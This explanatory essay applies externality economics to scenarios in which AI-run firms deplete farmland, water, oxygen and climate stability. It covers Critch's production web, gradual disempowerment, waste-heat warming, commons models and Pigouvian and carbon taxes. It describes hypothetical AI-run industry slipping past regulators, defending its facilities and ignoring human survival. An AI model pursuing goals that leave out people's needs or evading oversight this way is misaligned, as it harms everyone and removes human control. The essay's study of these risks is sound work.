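# Externalities, commons and planetary harm from AI-run industry

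## The scenario and the basic economic terms

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. Pollution is the standard example. A factory owner decides how much smoke to emit, and the people downwind breathe it. Economists have developed several remedies, including corrective taxes, private bargains between polluters and victims, tradable permits, and rules that the users of a shared resource make for themselves. They developed these remedies in economies where people own the firms, work in them and buy what they sell. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence describe a different economy, in which AI systems run most firms and the side effects of industry destroy Earth's habitability, meaning the physical conditions people need to live, such as tolerable temperatures, breathable air, fresh water and farmland.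 Whether the economists' remedies could prevent this depends a good deal on what the scenario assumes.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a detailed version of this scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and their operators hold power, with no single one in charge. His story starts with software that analyses a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that decline to use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

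The most automated companies close deals fastest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Critch calls this a production web, a group of companies that can keep operating with no input from anyone outside it.

People benefit from this for a long time. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. Regulators cannot follow what the companies do because their dealings have moved into digital currencies. Legal cases are also hard to bring, because competition policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The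 companies then deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and the machines do not, until nobody can survive. This loss is an unintended by-product of production.

Critch gives several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, while countries with loose regulation boom and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. All of them end the same way, because competition to produce drives the sequence no matter which company or government takes a given step. Critch therefore doubts that correcting or shutting down one company would be enough, and a remedy would have to work on the whole market at once.

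Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later retold the story with a less certain ending in *TASRA* (2023). In this version, people must eventually choose when and how to physically stop the production web. The best case is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. The worst is war with the automated companies, or extinction before anyone organises a defence. They also compare the production web to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater without any human involvement, and some of which release toxins that harm swimmers.

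*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to the whole economy, culture and states. Its central claim is that these systems have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people. Employers, for example, needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers. Once AI systems can fill those roles more cheaply, that reason for serving people weakens, even if no AI system ever seeks power. When people lose influence over one system, the loss also spreads to others, since companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but decide very little, or absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

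Researchers dispute whether any of this would happen. A sceptic would most doubt that the owners would disappear. If a firm's AI systems serve its shareholders, and the shareholders are running short of food and air, the firm should spend its money on food and air, and feeding people would cost a rich automated economy very little. For the owners to disappear, either the firms must stop serving them, or every owner must want to slow down but be unable to risk going first. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the danger to competition, because a company that keeps strict human oversight would lose ground to companies that do not. Most owners would probably accept oversight that cut their firm's growth by one per cent, but few would accept it if it halved that growth. Nobody has measured the effect for the kind of AI that the scenario needs. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote,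 Critch put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control to AI at 50%, but he offered the figure as a belief.

### Terms

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the decisions, including those about investment and negotiation, without routine human approval. A parcel company that uses software to plan its routes would qualify if the software also bought the vans, negotiated with the warehouse and opened new branches without anyone signing off, but not if the owner still decided whether to buy more vans.

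Externalities can be good or bad. A neighbour's wood stove harms you if it fills your bedroom with smoke, while a beekeeper's bees benefit the owner of the orchard next door by pollinating the trees for free. Neither the neighbour nor the beekeeper takes these effects into account when deciding what to do.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, is one that is hard to keep people out of and where each user's take leaves less for the others. In the simplest cases, the people who overfish later go hungry themselves, which gives them a reason to agree on limits, but a machine that needs no fish would not have that reason.

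A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person's use does not reduce for others. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, including residents who refused to help pay for it. Public goods therefore tend to be underfunded when contributions are voluntary.

Marginal benefit is the gain from one more unit of an activity, and marginal harm is the damage from that unit. Suppose a bar plays loud music after ten at night. The first extra hour earns the owner €90, the second €60, the third €40 and the fourth €20. The neighbours lose sleep that they value at €10 for the first hour, then €30, €50 and €80. Taking everyone together, the music should stop after two hours, because the third hour brings in €40 and does €50 of damage. The owner, who counts only the takings, plays for all four. The best level of a harmful activity is therefore usually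 above zero. Total harm is a poor guide to when to stop, because the decision depends on whether the next unit's harm exceeds its benefit.

### Four forms of human leverage

Human leverage is the means by which people can make a firm act against its own objective. It takes four forms: ownership, spending, labour and the force of the state.

Owners can dismiss managers or sell the company, but that power is less useful if the board cannot follow what the company does. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. They also cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning, because it began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

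Customers can refuse to buy, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so few firms can ignore them for long. But a firm in a closed production web sells to other firms. Workers can strike, resign or refuse an order. Payments for labour have stayed near 60% of US GDP for over a century, but full automation would push that share towards zero.

The state can tax, fine, imprison and, as a last resort, send soldiers to switch a factory off. It has been willing to do so for ordinary people partly because it needed them as taxpayers and recruits. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so have less need to listen to their citizens. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, draws the same comparison in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), warning that full automation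 could put every government in the position of a petrostate.

The four forms depend on one another. Most people spend what they earn from work, and most governments tax it, so the loss of labour would weaken the other three. A government could tax the AI-run firms and pay everyone an income, which would restore some spending power, but it would also leave people dependent on the government's goodwill just as the government came to need them less.

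If people kept firm control of the state, they could use it to apply the usual remedies, and the problem would resemble present-day environmental policy on a larger scale. The problem is harder when all four forms of leverage are weak, and the conclusions about taxes, bargains, permits and commons apply only to that case.

### Waste heat

Ordinary production could threaten a whole planet, and waste heat is the simplest example. Every use of energy produces it, however clean the source. Electricity that runs a motor or a computer chip ends up warming the surroundings. In the 1960s, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko pointed out that if energy use keeps growing exponentially, the heat people produce will eventually rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun.

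Balbi and Lingam (2024) work through the problem for Earth-like planets in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of primary energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, over the year. Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts per square metre of extra heat, nearly seventy times as much.

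For comparison, sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole sphere, night side included, that is 340, of which Earth reflects about 30%, leaving some 238 watts per square metre that the planet absorbs. In equilibrium the planet must radiate away everything it takes in, and the radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. The warming from a flow of waste heat Q is therefore

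ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15 °C). Ten doublings multiply energy use by 1,024 and bring Q to about 41 watts per square metre. The planet then has 17% more heat to shed, for which it needs an absolute temperature about 4% higher, and 4% of 288 is between 11 and 12 degrees. (A cruder sum, which starts from the 255 kelvin at which Earth as a whole radiates to space, gives about 10.)

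| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (TW) | Waste heat (W per m²) | Warming before feedbacks (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 660 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5,300 | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | 10,500 | 21 | 6 |
| 10 | 21,000 | 41 | 12 |
| 12 | 84,000 | 165 | 40 |

Balbi and Lingam compare such figures with limits from earlier studies. Simulations of interacting species suggest that rapid warming of about 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide. At about 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and other placental mammals. At around 42 °C, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it loses much of its liquid water.

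The formula is deliberately simple. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the heat trapped by the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, and Balbi and Lingam regard its results as underestimates. When they checked it against a climate simulation for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They also treat all the energy that industry consumes as waste heat, which is close to the truth for fossil and nuclear power. Because the growth is exponential, cutting the heat to a tenth would delay each row of the table by only a little over three doubling times.

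Waste heat also shows how firms that each do almost nothing wrong can together harm the planet. A firm that used as much energy as all of humanity does now would warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree, but a thousand such firms would warm it by nearly 12 degrees.

Solar power differs because a panel draws on sunlight that was arriving anyway, most of which would have warmed the ground, so only some of the heat from its electricity is new. The extra heat comes from light that the site used to reflect and the dark panel now absorbs. If the ground reflects 30% of the light and the panel reflects none, the extra heat is 30% of the light that the panel takes in. Balbi and Lingam call this a lower bound because it ignores the panel's inefficiency. On such ground, a panel that turns 20% of the light into electricity adds 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, which is more than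 a perfectly efficient source of another kind would add. Over dark sea or forest, the panel would add far less.

Solar power on the ground also needs a large area. To collect 21,000 TW under a cloudless sky, panels of 100% efficiency would have to cover about 12% of Earth's surface, oceans included, and panels of 20% efficiency about 60%. At that scale, the loss of farmland might well threaten people before the heat did. Panels in space could send power to Earth without taking up this land, but that power would add heat to the planet, as power from a reactor would.

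### How fast automated industry could grow

Energy use has grown by an average of 2% a year since about 1800. At that rate it doubles every 35 years and grows about a thousandfold in 350. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of even 1% a year, if it never stopped, would end habitable conditions within about a thousand years. The problem can wait at these rates, but it is more pressing in the scenario of AI-run industry because some estimates of growth there are far higher.

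The best-known recent estimate is that physical output would double roughly every year. It comes from Binder, though many readers learned of it when he was a guest on a podcast by the research organisation Forethought. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he starts from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other and what machines and buildings each one holds. He then estimates how fast this stock of equipment could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output. He assumes that technology otherwise stays at its 2017 level.

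If labour is free and equipment is used as much as it is today, the doubling time is 1.1 years. Binder then charges $30,000 for each robot body, includes the cost of computing hardware, raises the cost of mining and energy, and allows for construction delays. He also assumes that plants run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, which speeds growth up again. With all these changes, the doubling time is 1.2 years. If people consume a sizeable share of the output, it lengthens to about 2.2 years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power also slows growth, and Binder puts the doubling time in that case closer to two years than one. His central estimate falls to between four and eight months in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he lets production methods change to suit robots.

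These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machine-building and heavy industry. The present economy would need several years to reach that point. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then double again in two.

Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion about the direction, finding that the full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically and shrink labour's share of income. Many economists doubt that production will be fully automated, and Binder notes that a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate estimates AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1% over ten years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive and explosive growth plausible, but it warns against high confidence and leaves open questions that include regulation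 and physical bottlenecks. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the production of advanced chips could be a bottleneck, but still expected fast growth. Another reader, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on a discussion forum, judged that Binder shows such growth to be possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because a maximum rate of self-reproduction is only an upper limit, and governments or owners may choose slower growth. Binder thinks such restraint would be unstable, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

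There is also a gap between Binder's estimate and the table above, because ten doublings is a thousandfold expansion and he expects his assumption of fixed technology to fail within the first few. New technology might use less energy per unit of output, move industry off the planet, or speed everything up. If energy use did keep pace with output at his rates, ten doublings would take ten to twenty years once the heavy-industrial economy was in place. The oceans would delay some of the warming, but two doublings would be enough to raise the heat flow from a level that eventually warms the planet by 3 °C to one that eventually warms it by 12 °C. Two doublings take seventy years at the historical rate of growth and two to four years at Binder's.

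## Shared resource or harm to outsiders

The firms would have a reason of their own to hold back only if the damage hurt them. In that case, all of them would do better under a common limit, so they would have grounds for an agreement. They would have no such grounds if the damage hurt only outsiders. Writers on the environment often call both situations a "tragedy of the commons", as did the essay that made the phrase famous.

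### The overgrazed pasture

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps everything he earns from selling it, a gain of about 1, but the animal eats grass that the other cattle need. Suppose this costs the herdsmen 1 as a group. If a hundred herdsmen share that cost equally, the owner loses only 0.01, and he would still profit if the animal cost the group 50. He and the other herdsmen therefore keep adding animals until no grass is left. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* traces the argument to the nineteenth-century economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked why common land was so much barer than the enclosed fields beside it.

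Everyone who overgrazes the pasture also depends on it, so each herdsman would vote for a limit on herds if he trusted it to bind the others. Hardin's remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", relies on this. His examples include taxes and parking meters. He writes that people grumble about taxes but accept compulsory ones because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience. He thought a commons without private property or coercion was bound to fail, though the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found many communities that had sustained one under their own rules.

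The essay then describes pollution as the same tragedy in reverse, in which people put sewage, fumes and waste heat into the commons instead of taking grass out. Each polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up, so everybody dumps, and we end up "fouling our own nest". This fits a town where every household burns coal and breathes the smoke, but it fits poorly with another of Hardin's examples, the factory owner on the bank of a stream who thinks he has a natural right to muddy the water. The mud flows away from him, so if he has no use for clean water, he loses nothing, and a limit on mud would only cost him money. The people downstream can still coerce him, but the coercion is no longer mutual, and they need more power than he has.

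Even a shared interest in environmental limits does not guarantee that they will be kept. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which researchers consider conditions safe for human development. Nearly all the decisions that led there were made by people, who themselves needed a habitable planet.

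### What the machines would still need

The machines in Critch's story do not need food or air. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a similar result from economic theory. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) In one of its scenarios, an AI system divides the economy's output among several goods, but its objective leaves out some that people need to survive, such as fresh water, oxygen and a survivable air temperature. Supplying those goods uses up resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the system supplies as little of them as it can.

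Oxygen is probably the clearest example of something that people need but machines can do without. Engines need it to burn fuel, but electric machinery does not, and oxygen rusts its steel. Farmland would be useful to AI-run firms mainly as a site for factories or solar panels.

Water is harder to classify as a shared resource or a harm to outsiders. Data centres already use it, as O'Neill and colleagues mention, and much of it goes on cooling. But seawater or treated sewage can also cool them, so a firm might work hard to secure its water supply without caring whether anyone could drink it.

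Cooling is a more promising shared need, and Growiec and Prettner list it among the physical limits that could slow the growth of AI. A chip or a motor has to pass its heat to something cooler, which costs more on a warmer planet. Firms would therefore lose something from the waste heat they produce together. However, chips run at temperatures that would kill a person, so warming that people could not survive might only make a firm spend more on fans and pumps.

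Firms would also want a stable climate, because storms bring down power lines and rising seas flood ports and factories. But their interest only partly overlaps with ours. Change and extremes do most of the damage to equipment, while people also need the temperature to stay within a particular range. A planet that settled at a steady 15 °C above today's average might suit the firms well enough. Firms could also protect themselves by building sea walls or moving.

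Firms' most important shared need today is people. A factory that poisons its town loses workers and customers, and its owner may live there. The harm reaches the firm through labour, spending and ownership, three of the four forms of human leverage. As these weaken, less of the harm reaches the firm, and what was partly a commons problem becomes harm to outsiders. Loss of habitability in the scenario therefore looks like a large harm to outsiders that includes a smaller commons problem. The proportions are guesswork, since they depend on machines that do not exist yet.

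### The hundred-firm example

Suppose 100 identical firms each emit q units of a harmful by-product, and each gains 100q − q²/2 from doing so, measured in money. The marginal benefit is the slope of that expression, 100 − q, so an extra unit is worth about 100 to a firm that emits almost nothing, 50 to a firm that already emits 50 units, and nothing to a firm that emits 100. Every unit does 60 of harm in total, whichever firm emits it.

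At the efficient level, the last unit's benefit equals its harm. Setting 100 − q = 60 gives q = 40 for each firm. This level is the same no matter who suffers the harm, but what the firms would actually do depends on who does.

In Case A, 20 of the 60 in harm from each unit falls on the firms together, perhaps as higher cooling costs, and the other 40 falls on people. The firms share their 20 equally, so each bears only 20/100 = 0.2 of the harm from its own extra unit. A firm acting alone emits until 100 − q = 0.2, which gives 99.8 units. If all 100 firms make a pact to maximise their joint profit, they have to count the full 20 in harm that each unit does to them, so they set 100 − q = 20, which gives 80 units. They still ignore the 40 that falls on people, who are not part of the pact.

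In Case B, all 60 falls on people. A firm acting alone emits until 100 − q = 0, which gives 100 units. Firms in a pact would also choose 100, because no firm's emissions harm another firm.

The table shows what each outcome is worth. For example, a firm that emits 80 units in Case A gains 100 × 80 − 80²/2 = 4,800. The 100 firms' share of the harm is 100 × 80 × 20 = 160,000, or 1,600 each, which leaves each firm 3,200. People lose 40 × 80 = 3,200 for each firm.

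| Case and outcome | Emissions per firm | Net gain to each firm | Harm to people, per firm | Firm's gain minus people's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, each firm alone | 99.8 | 3,004 | 3,992 | −988 |
| A, pact among firms | 80 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| A, efficient level | 40 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| B, with or without a pact | 100 | 5,000 | 6,000 | −1,000 |
| B, efficient level | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 |

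In Case A, the pact makes every firm better off by 196 and cuts emissions about a third of the way from 99.8 to the efficient level of 40. The firms would not choose to go further, since the efficient level would leave each of them 800 worse off than the pact does. In general, a pact among firms reduces emissions to 100 minus the part of the harm that falls on the firms. If they bore 50 of the 60, the pact would reduce emissions to 50, most of the way to the efficient level.

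The pact is also fragile. If 99 firms keep to 80 units and one goes back to 99.8, that firm gains about 200 from the extra emissions and bears about 4 of the extra harm, so it ends up about 196 better off by breaking the pact. Every firm has this incentive, and a treaty among many countries has the same weakness.

In Case B, there is no pact to break. Trust, communication and good monitoring help the users of a pasture, but here they would only help the firms agree to emit 100 units each. Merging all the firms into one would change nothing either, because the harm does not come from their relations with one another, whether the loss of control is gradual or sudden.

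*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two kinds of intervention. One is to reduce the competitive pressure to produce, and the other is to give every AI system a strong enough preference against human extinction. In Case B, less competition would not help people as long as the firms' objectives left them out. A firm whose AI system counted harm to people as a loss would stop at 40 units. But it would earn 3,200 while its rivals earned 5,000, and if the more profitable firms grew faster, its share of the economy would shrink. So competition matters once some firms count harm to people as a loss, which supports the essay's view that both interventions are valuable and arguably necessary.

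This simplified example has no threshold, because the harm per unit stays at 60 however much the firms emit. It also puts a price on harm to people, which is awkward when the harm is extinction.

### A hazard that rises with output

Growiec and Prettner approach extinction differently, through a hazard rate. This is the chance per year that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. They start from a formula in earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on economies that people still control:

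m = m̃ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here m is the hazard rate, C is consumption, H is the stock of "safety goods" that reduce the danger, and the other symbols are positive constants. In the earlier work, the hazard first rises as the economy grows. Once people are rich, they value extra safety more than extra consumption, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. This hump-shaped path is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist who proposed a similar curve for inequality.

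If an AI system takes over the economy and its goals become fixed before anyone discovers that growth is dangerous, it builds no safety goods. The term for those goods drops out of the formula, so the hazard keeps rising with consumption and extinction is certain to happen eventually.

For their calculations, Growiec and Prettner use milder formulas than this one. In one of them, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, m = ε × ln C. If consumption starts at 1, which stands for bare subsistence, and grows exponentially at rate g, then ln C = gt after t years and the hazard is εgt. It rises in a straight line even though the economy grows exponentially. The chance of surviving to year t is e^(−εgt²/2), and adding up these chances over all future years gives the expected time to extinction:

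√(π / (2εg))

Suppose ε = 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration. If consumption grows at 30% a year, doubling about every 2.3 years, the hazard reaches 1.5% a year after fifty years. Humanity has a 69% chance of surviving those fifty years, and its expected survival time is 72 years. At 5% growth, the expected survival time is 177 years. This time is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves it.

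In another version, the hazard levels off at a ceiling, and a benevolent planner decides how high a ceiling to accept in exchange for fast growth. The alternative is growth of 1.75% a year with no such risk. With fast growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If value rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner accepts a ceiling of about 1.7% a year. If value flattens out somewhat faster, which fits most of the estimates Growiec and Prettner cite, the planner accepts about 0.009% a year, or one chance in 11,000. They warn that economists have rarely applied these measures of individual risk-taking to the extinction of a species, so the exact figures deserve caution.

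The formula's fit to a polluted planet depends on the link between output and damage, which O'Neill and colleagues expect to hold. One reason is the rebound effect, in which a factory that becomes more efficient uses the savings to produce more. They also think the scale of explosive growth would probably outweigh any gains in efficiency. That is plausible for energy and land, but it is a forecast about technologies nobody has built. The formula also covers more than pollution. Growiec and Prettner include nuclear war, engineered weapons and the loss of human purpose among the side effects of growth.

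The model has a single AI decision-maker, so it has no commons and no competition. Its system still provides for human consumption and goes wrong through ignorance, because its goals became fixed too early. With many firms, knowledge would not be enough, because safety goods that protect the whole planet are a public good. In Case B, a firm that knew the exact hazard would still gain nothing by paying for them. The hazard would also have to depend on total output instead of human consumption, since a production web could expand while people consumed less.

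### Firms that lay off one another's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models many competing firms, but the externality is lost consumer demand rather than pollution. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and every firm that sells to them loses revenue.

Each firm in the model chooses what share α of its tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm s, a worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. Tasks become harder to automate as the firm automates more, which adds a cost that rises by k with each further step. Each automated task also reduces consumer demand by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that new jobs or transfers replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products.

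All N firms share the lost demand equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of it. It automates until s − ℓ/N = kα. If the firms chose together to maximise their joint profit, they would count all of ℓ and stop at s − ℓ = kα. The gap between the two levels of α, which economists call a wedge, is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

The algebra is the same as in Case A. Setting s = 100, ℓ = 20, k = 1 and N = 100 gives α = 99.8 when firms act alone and α = 80 when they act together, a wedge of 19.8. These numbers only show the resemblance, because α is a share in the model and cannot exceed 1. For more realistic values, suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and they recover 30% of lost income. Firms in a market with very many competitors then automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

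Firms automate too much even when they foresee the resulting loss of demand, because other firms' choices affect a firm's profit but not which level of automation is most profitable for it. More competition and better AI both widen the gap between the level of automation firms choose and the level that would be most profitable for them collectively. A monopolist would have no such gap, because it would bear the whole loss of demand. If AI also raises output, each firm automates further to take market share from its rivals, but none gains any because they all do the same.

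Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies, using the level that maximises the firms' joint profit as their benchmark.

| Policy | Effect on the wedge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Narrows it | Workers who find new jobs go on spending |
| Universal basic income | None | Everyone gets the same payment however much firms automate |
| Tax on profits | None | A firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants the largest profit |
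| Shares for workers | Narrows it | Some of the profit returns to the firms as spending |
| Pact among some of the firms | Narrows it | Members ignore what they cost non-members |
| Tax on each automated task | Removes it | Each firm pays for the sales it costs its rivals |

The required tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task, or 19.8 with the numbers above. A pact that included every firm would also work, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that one could form. Any member would profit by breaking it, and outsiders cannot easily see how much a firm has automated. Automation is also hard to undo, so punishing a cheat would achieve little. A pact of only 50 firms would bring its members down from 99.8 to 90.

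Their conclusion that only a tax removes the wedge applies only to these six policies. A legal limit on automation, which is not one of the six, would also remove it in a model this simple. The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and it has not been tested against data. Its distinctive sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the externality would become positive and firms would automate too slowly.

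One hopeful result of the model is that over-automation hurts the firms' owners as well as the workers, which gives the owners a reason to support a tax. That reason depends on λ. In a production web, where firms sell mainly to one another, λ and ℓ would both be close to zero. The wedge would disappear, and firms in the example above would choose 100 whether they acted alone or together, as in Case B. The workers would still have lost their wages, but the firms would no longer depend on their spending.

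## Pigouvian taxes

When all the harm from industry falls on people, as in Case B, the firms have no reason of their own to emit less. A government can give them one by charging for each unit of emissions. The classic argument for such a charge is in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by Arthur Pigou, an English economist. Pigou observes that industrialists generally look only at the private return on an investment, so they invest too much when it harms others. His remedy, quoted in the blog post *Pigouvian taxes and bounties* by Conversable Economist (2017), is for the state to tax such investments and to pay "bounties", or subsidies, for those with good side effects.

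### The tax in the hundred-firm example

A Pigouvian tax charges a firm, for each unit it emits, an amount equal to the harm that unit does to others. In Case B, that harm is 60. A firm taxed t per unit gains 100q − q²/2 − tq from emitting q units, so it emits until its marginal benefit, 100 − q, falls to t. A tax of 60 therefore cuts each firm's emissions from 100 units to the efficient 40. In Case A, each firm already bears 0.2 of the 60 in harm from its own extra unit, so the right tax is 59.8.

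With the tax, a Case B firm gains 3,200 from its 40 units, pays 2,400 and keeps 800. Its payment equals the harm it still does, so the government could fully compensate the people harmed. The firms would cut their emissions just as much if the government spent the money on something else. The government doesn't need to know what emissions are worth to each firm. If one firm's marginal benefit were 150 − q, the same tax would lead it to stop at 90, its efficient level.

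Only the charge on the next unit changes a firm's behaviour. A flat fee of 2,400 per firm would raise the same revenue, but every firm would keep emitting 100 units, because one more would cost it nothing. Sweden's carbon tax had a milder form of this fault before 2005, because its design gave the firms with the highest emissions the lowest marginal cost, according to SNS's *Marginal pricing of carbon dioxide emissions leads to climate change adaptation*.

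The result also requires the government to measure emissions and value the harm, firms to respond to cost and be able to pay, and someone to be able to collect the tax.

### Measuring and valuing the harm

Governments can often measure a harm through something they already meter. The Government of Sweden's report *Sweden's carbon tax* explains that burning a fuel releases carbon dioxide in proportion to the fuel's carbon content, so Sweden can tax the fuel without measuring emissions. A tax on waste heat could similarly be based on energy consumption, with a separate rate for solar power.

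Harm is much harder to value. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, argued that governments generally cannot do it. Too many activities affect too many people, and much of the damage, such as illness or an ugly view, has no market price. The tax must also match the marginal harm at the efficient level of pollution, which nobody has yet seen. In their example, a factory does 50 cents of damage per unit of output today but would do only 20 cents after fitting the right smoke controls, so the correct tax is 20 cents. (The hundred-firm example avoids this complication because each unit does 60 of harm at every level.)

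They proposed choosing a physical standard instead, such as a maximum sulphur dioxide content for a city's air. The government would tax every polluter at the same rate per unit and raise the rate until the air met the standard, so it wouldn't need to know how much harm each unit does. In Case B, a government that wanted total emissions of 4,000 units might try a tax of 30, see the firms emit 7,000, and raise the tax to 60.

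Baumol and Oates admit that the standard is somewhat arbitrary, but they prove that a uniform tax meets it at the lowest cost. Suppose two factories emit 100 tonnes each and the government wants to halve the total. One can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne and the other for €100. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, the cuts cost €5,500. With a tax of €50 a tonne, the first factory cuts all 100 tonnes, the second pays the tax, and the cuts cost €1,000. In a water pollution case that Baumol and Oates cite, a uniform tax would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

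Their method suits habitability, where putting a price on the harm makes little sense. People might decide, for example, that waste heat should warm the planet by no more than 1 °C. By the formula given earlier, that limit would allow about 1,700 TW of energy use, some 85 times today's level. The tax on energy would have to rise until firms kept total use within that limit.

However, the government has to raise the tax as the number of firms grows if it wants to hold emissions steady. In Case B, holding total emissions at 4,000 units requires a tax of 60 with 100 firms, 80 with 200 and 90 with 400. Baumol and Oates expected governments to learn the right rate from experience and wanted firms to have warning of changes. At Binder's rates, industry could double between one annual budget and the next, which is an argument for capping total emissions instead.

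### Firms that pursue growth

An AI-run firm might pursue output or growth instead of profit. Baumol and Oates's proof still applies, because it assumes that firms produce their chosen output as cheaply as possible, whatever their reason for choosing it. A firm that wants to grow has good reason to keep costs down, since wasting money leaves it less to invest. The proof also assumes that no firm can influence the tax rate or the prices of what it buys.

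A growth-seeking firm may need a higher tax, though. Suppose a firm wants the largest output it can produce without making a loss, and its output rises in step with its emissions. With no tax, it emits 200 units, the level at which its profit, 100q − q²/2, falls to zero. A tax of 60 cuts emissions to 80 units, and a tax of 80 cuts them to 40. A government following Pigou's rule would keep the tax at 60. If it followed Baumol and Oates instead, it would raise the rate because emissions were still above the standard.

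A Pigouvian tax depends on the firm having a budget, because money that goes to the government cannot also buy steel or chips. If a firm can get land, ore and electricity without paying for them, it gives up nothing by owing tax. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the somewhat similar position of state-owned factories whose losses the government covered, so that prices had little effect on them.

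A production web could escape the tax without stealing anything. If its firms mined their own ore, generated their own power and settled their debts in their own currency, a tax in euros would take nothing they needed. The government could demand electricity or chips instead, but if the firms refused, it would have to seize them. So a price can control a firm with unusual goals as long as the firm has to buy what it needs from people, or people can force it to pay.

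Ability to pay matters even for an ordinary firm. In the example, no firm would emit anything if the tax were above 100, because the tax would exceed the benefit of even the first unit. A tax that reflected the full harm of extinction would therefore amount to a ban. Cutting emissions can also take money that a firm does not have. *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson, Strömberg and colleagues, 2022) found that Swedish manufacturers with tighter finances responded less to the price of carbon. Evasion and bankruptcy also create enforcement problems.

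### The record of carbon taxes

Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor (€23) per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2026, the rate for coal and natural gas had reached 1,520 kronor (€138). Administering the tax costs only around 0.1% of its revenue, according to *Cars, Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson, 2017).

Andersson studied transport, Sweden's largest source of emissions, which the carbon tax covers almost completely. He built a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted average of other developed countries that had no carbon tax and whose transport emissions had followed a similar path before 1990. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions averaged 10.9% lower than synthetic Sweden's, a difference of 2.5 million tonnes a year. Part of this came from a 25% value-added tax that Sweden put on fuel in 1990, and Andersson attributed a 6.3% reduction in emissions to the carbon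 tax alone.

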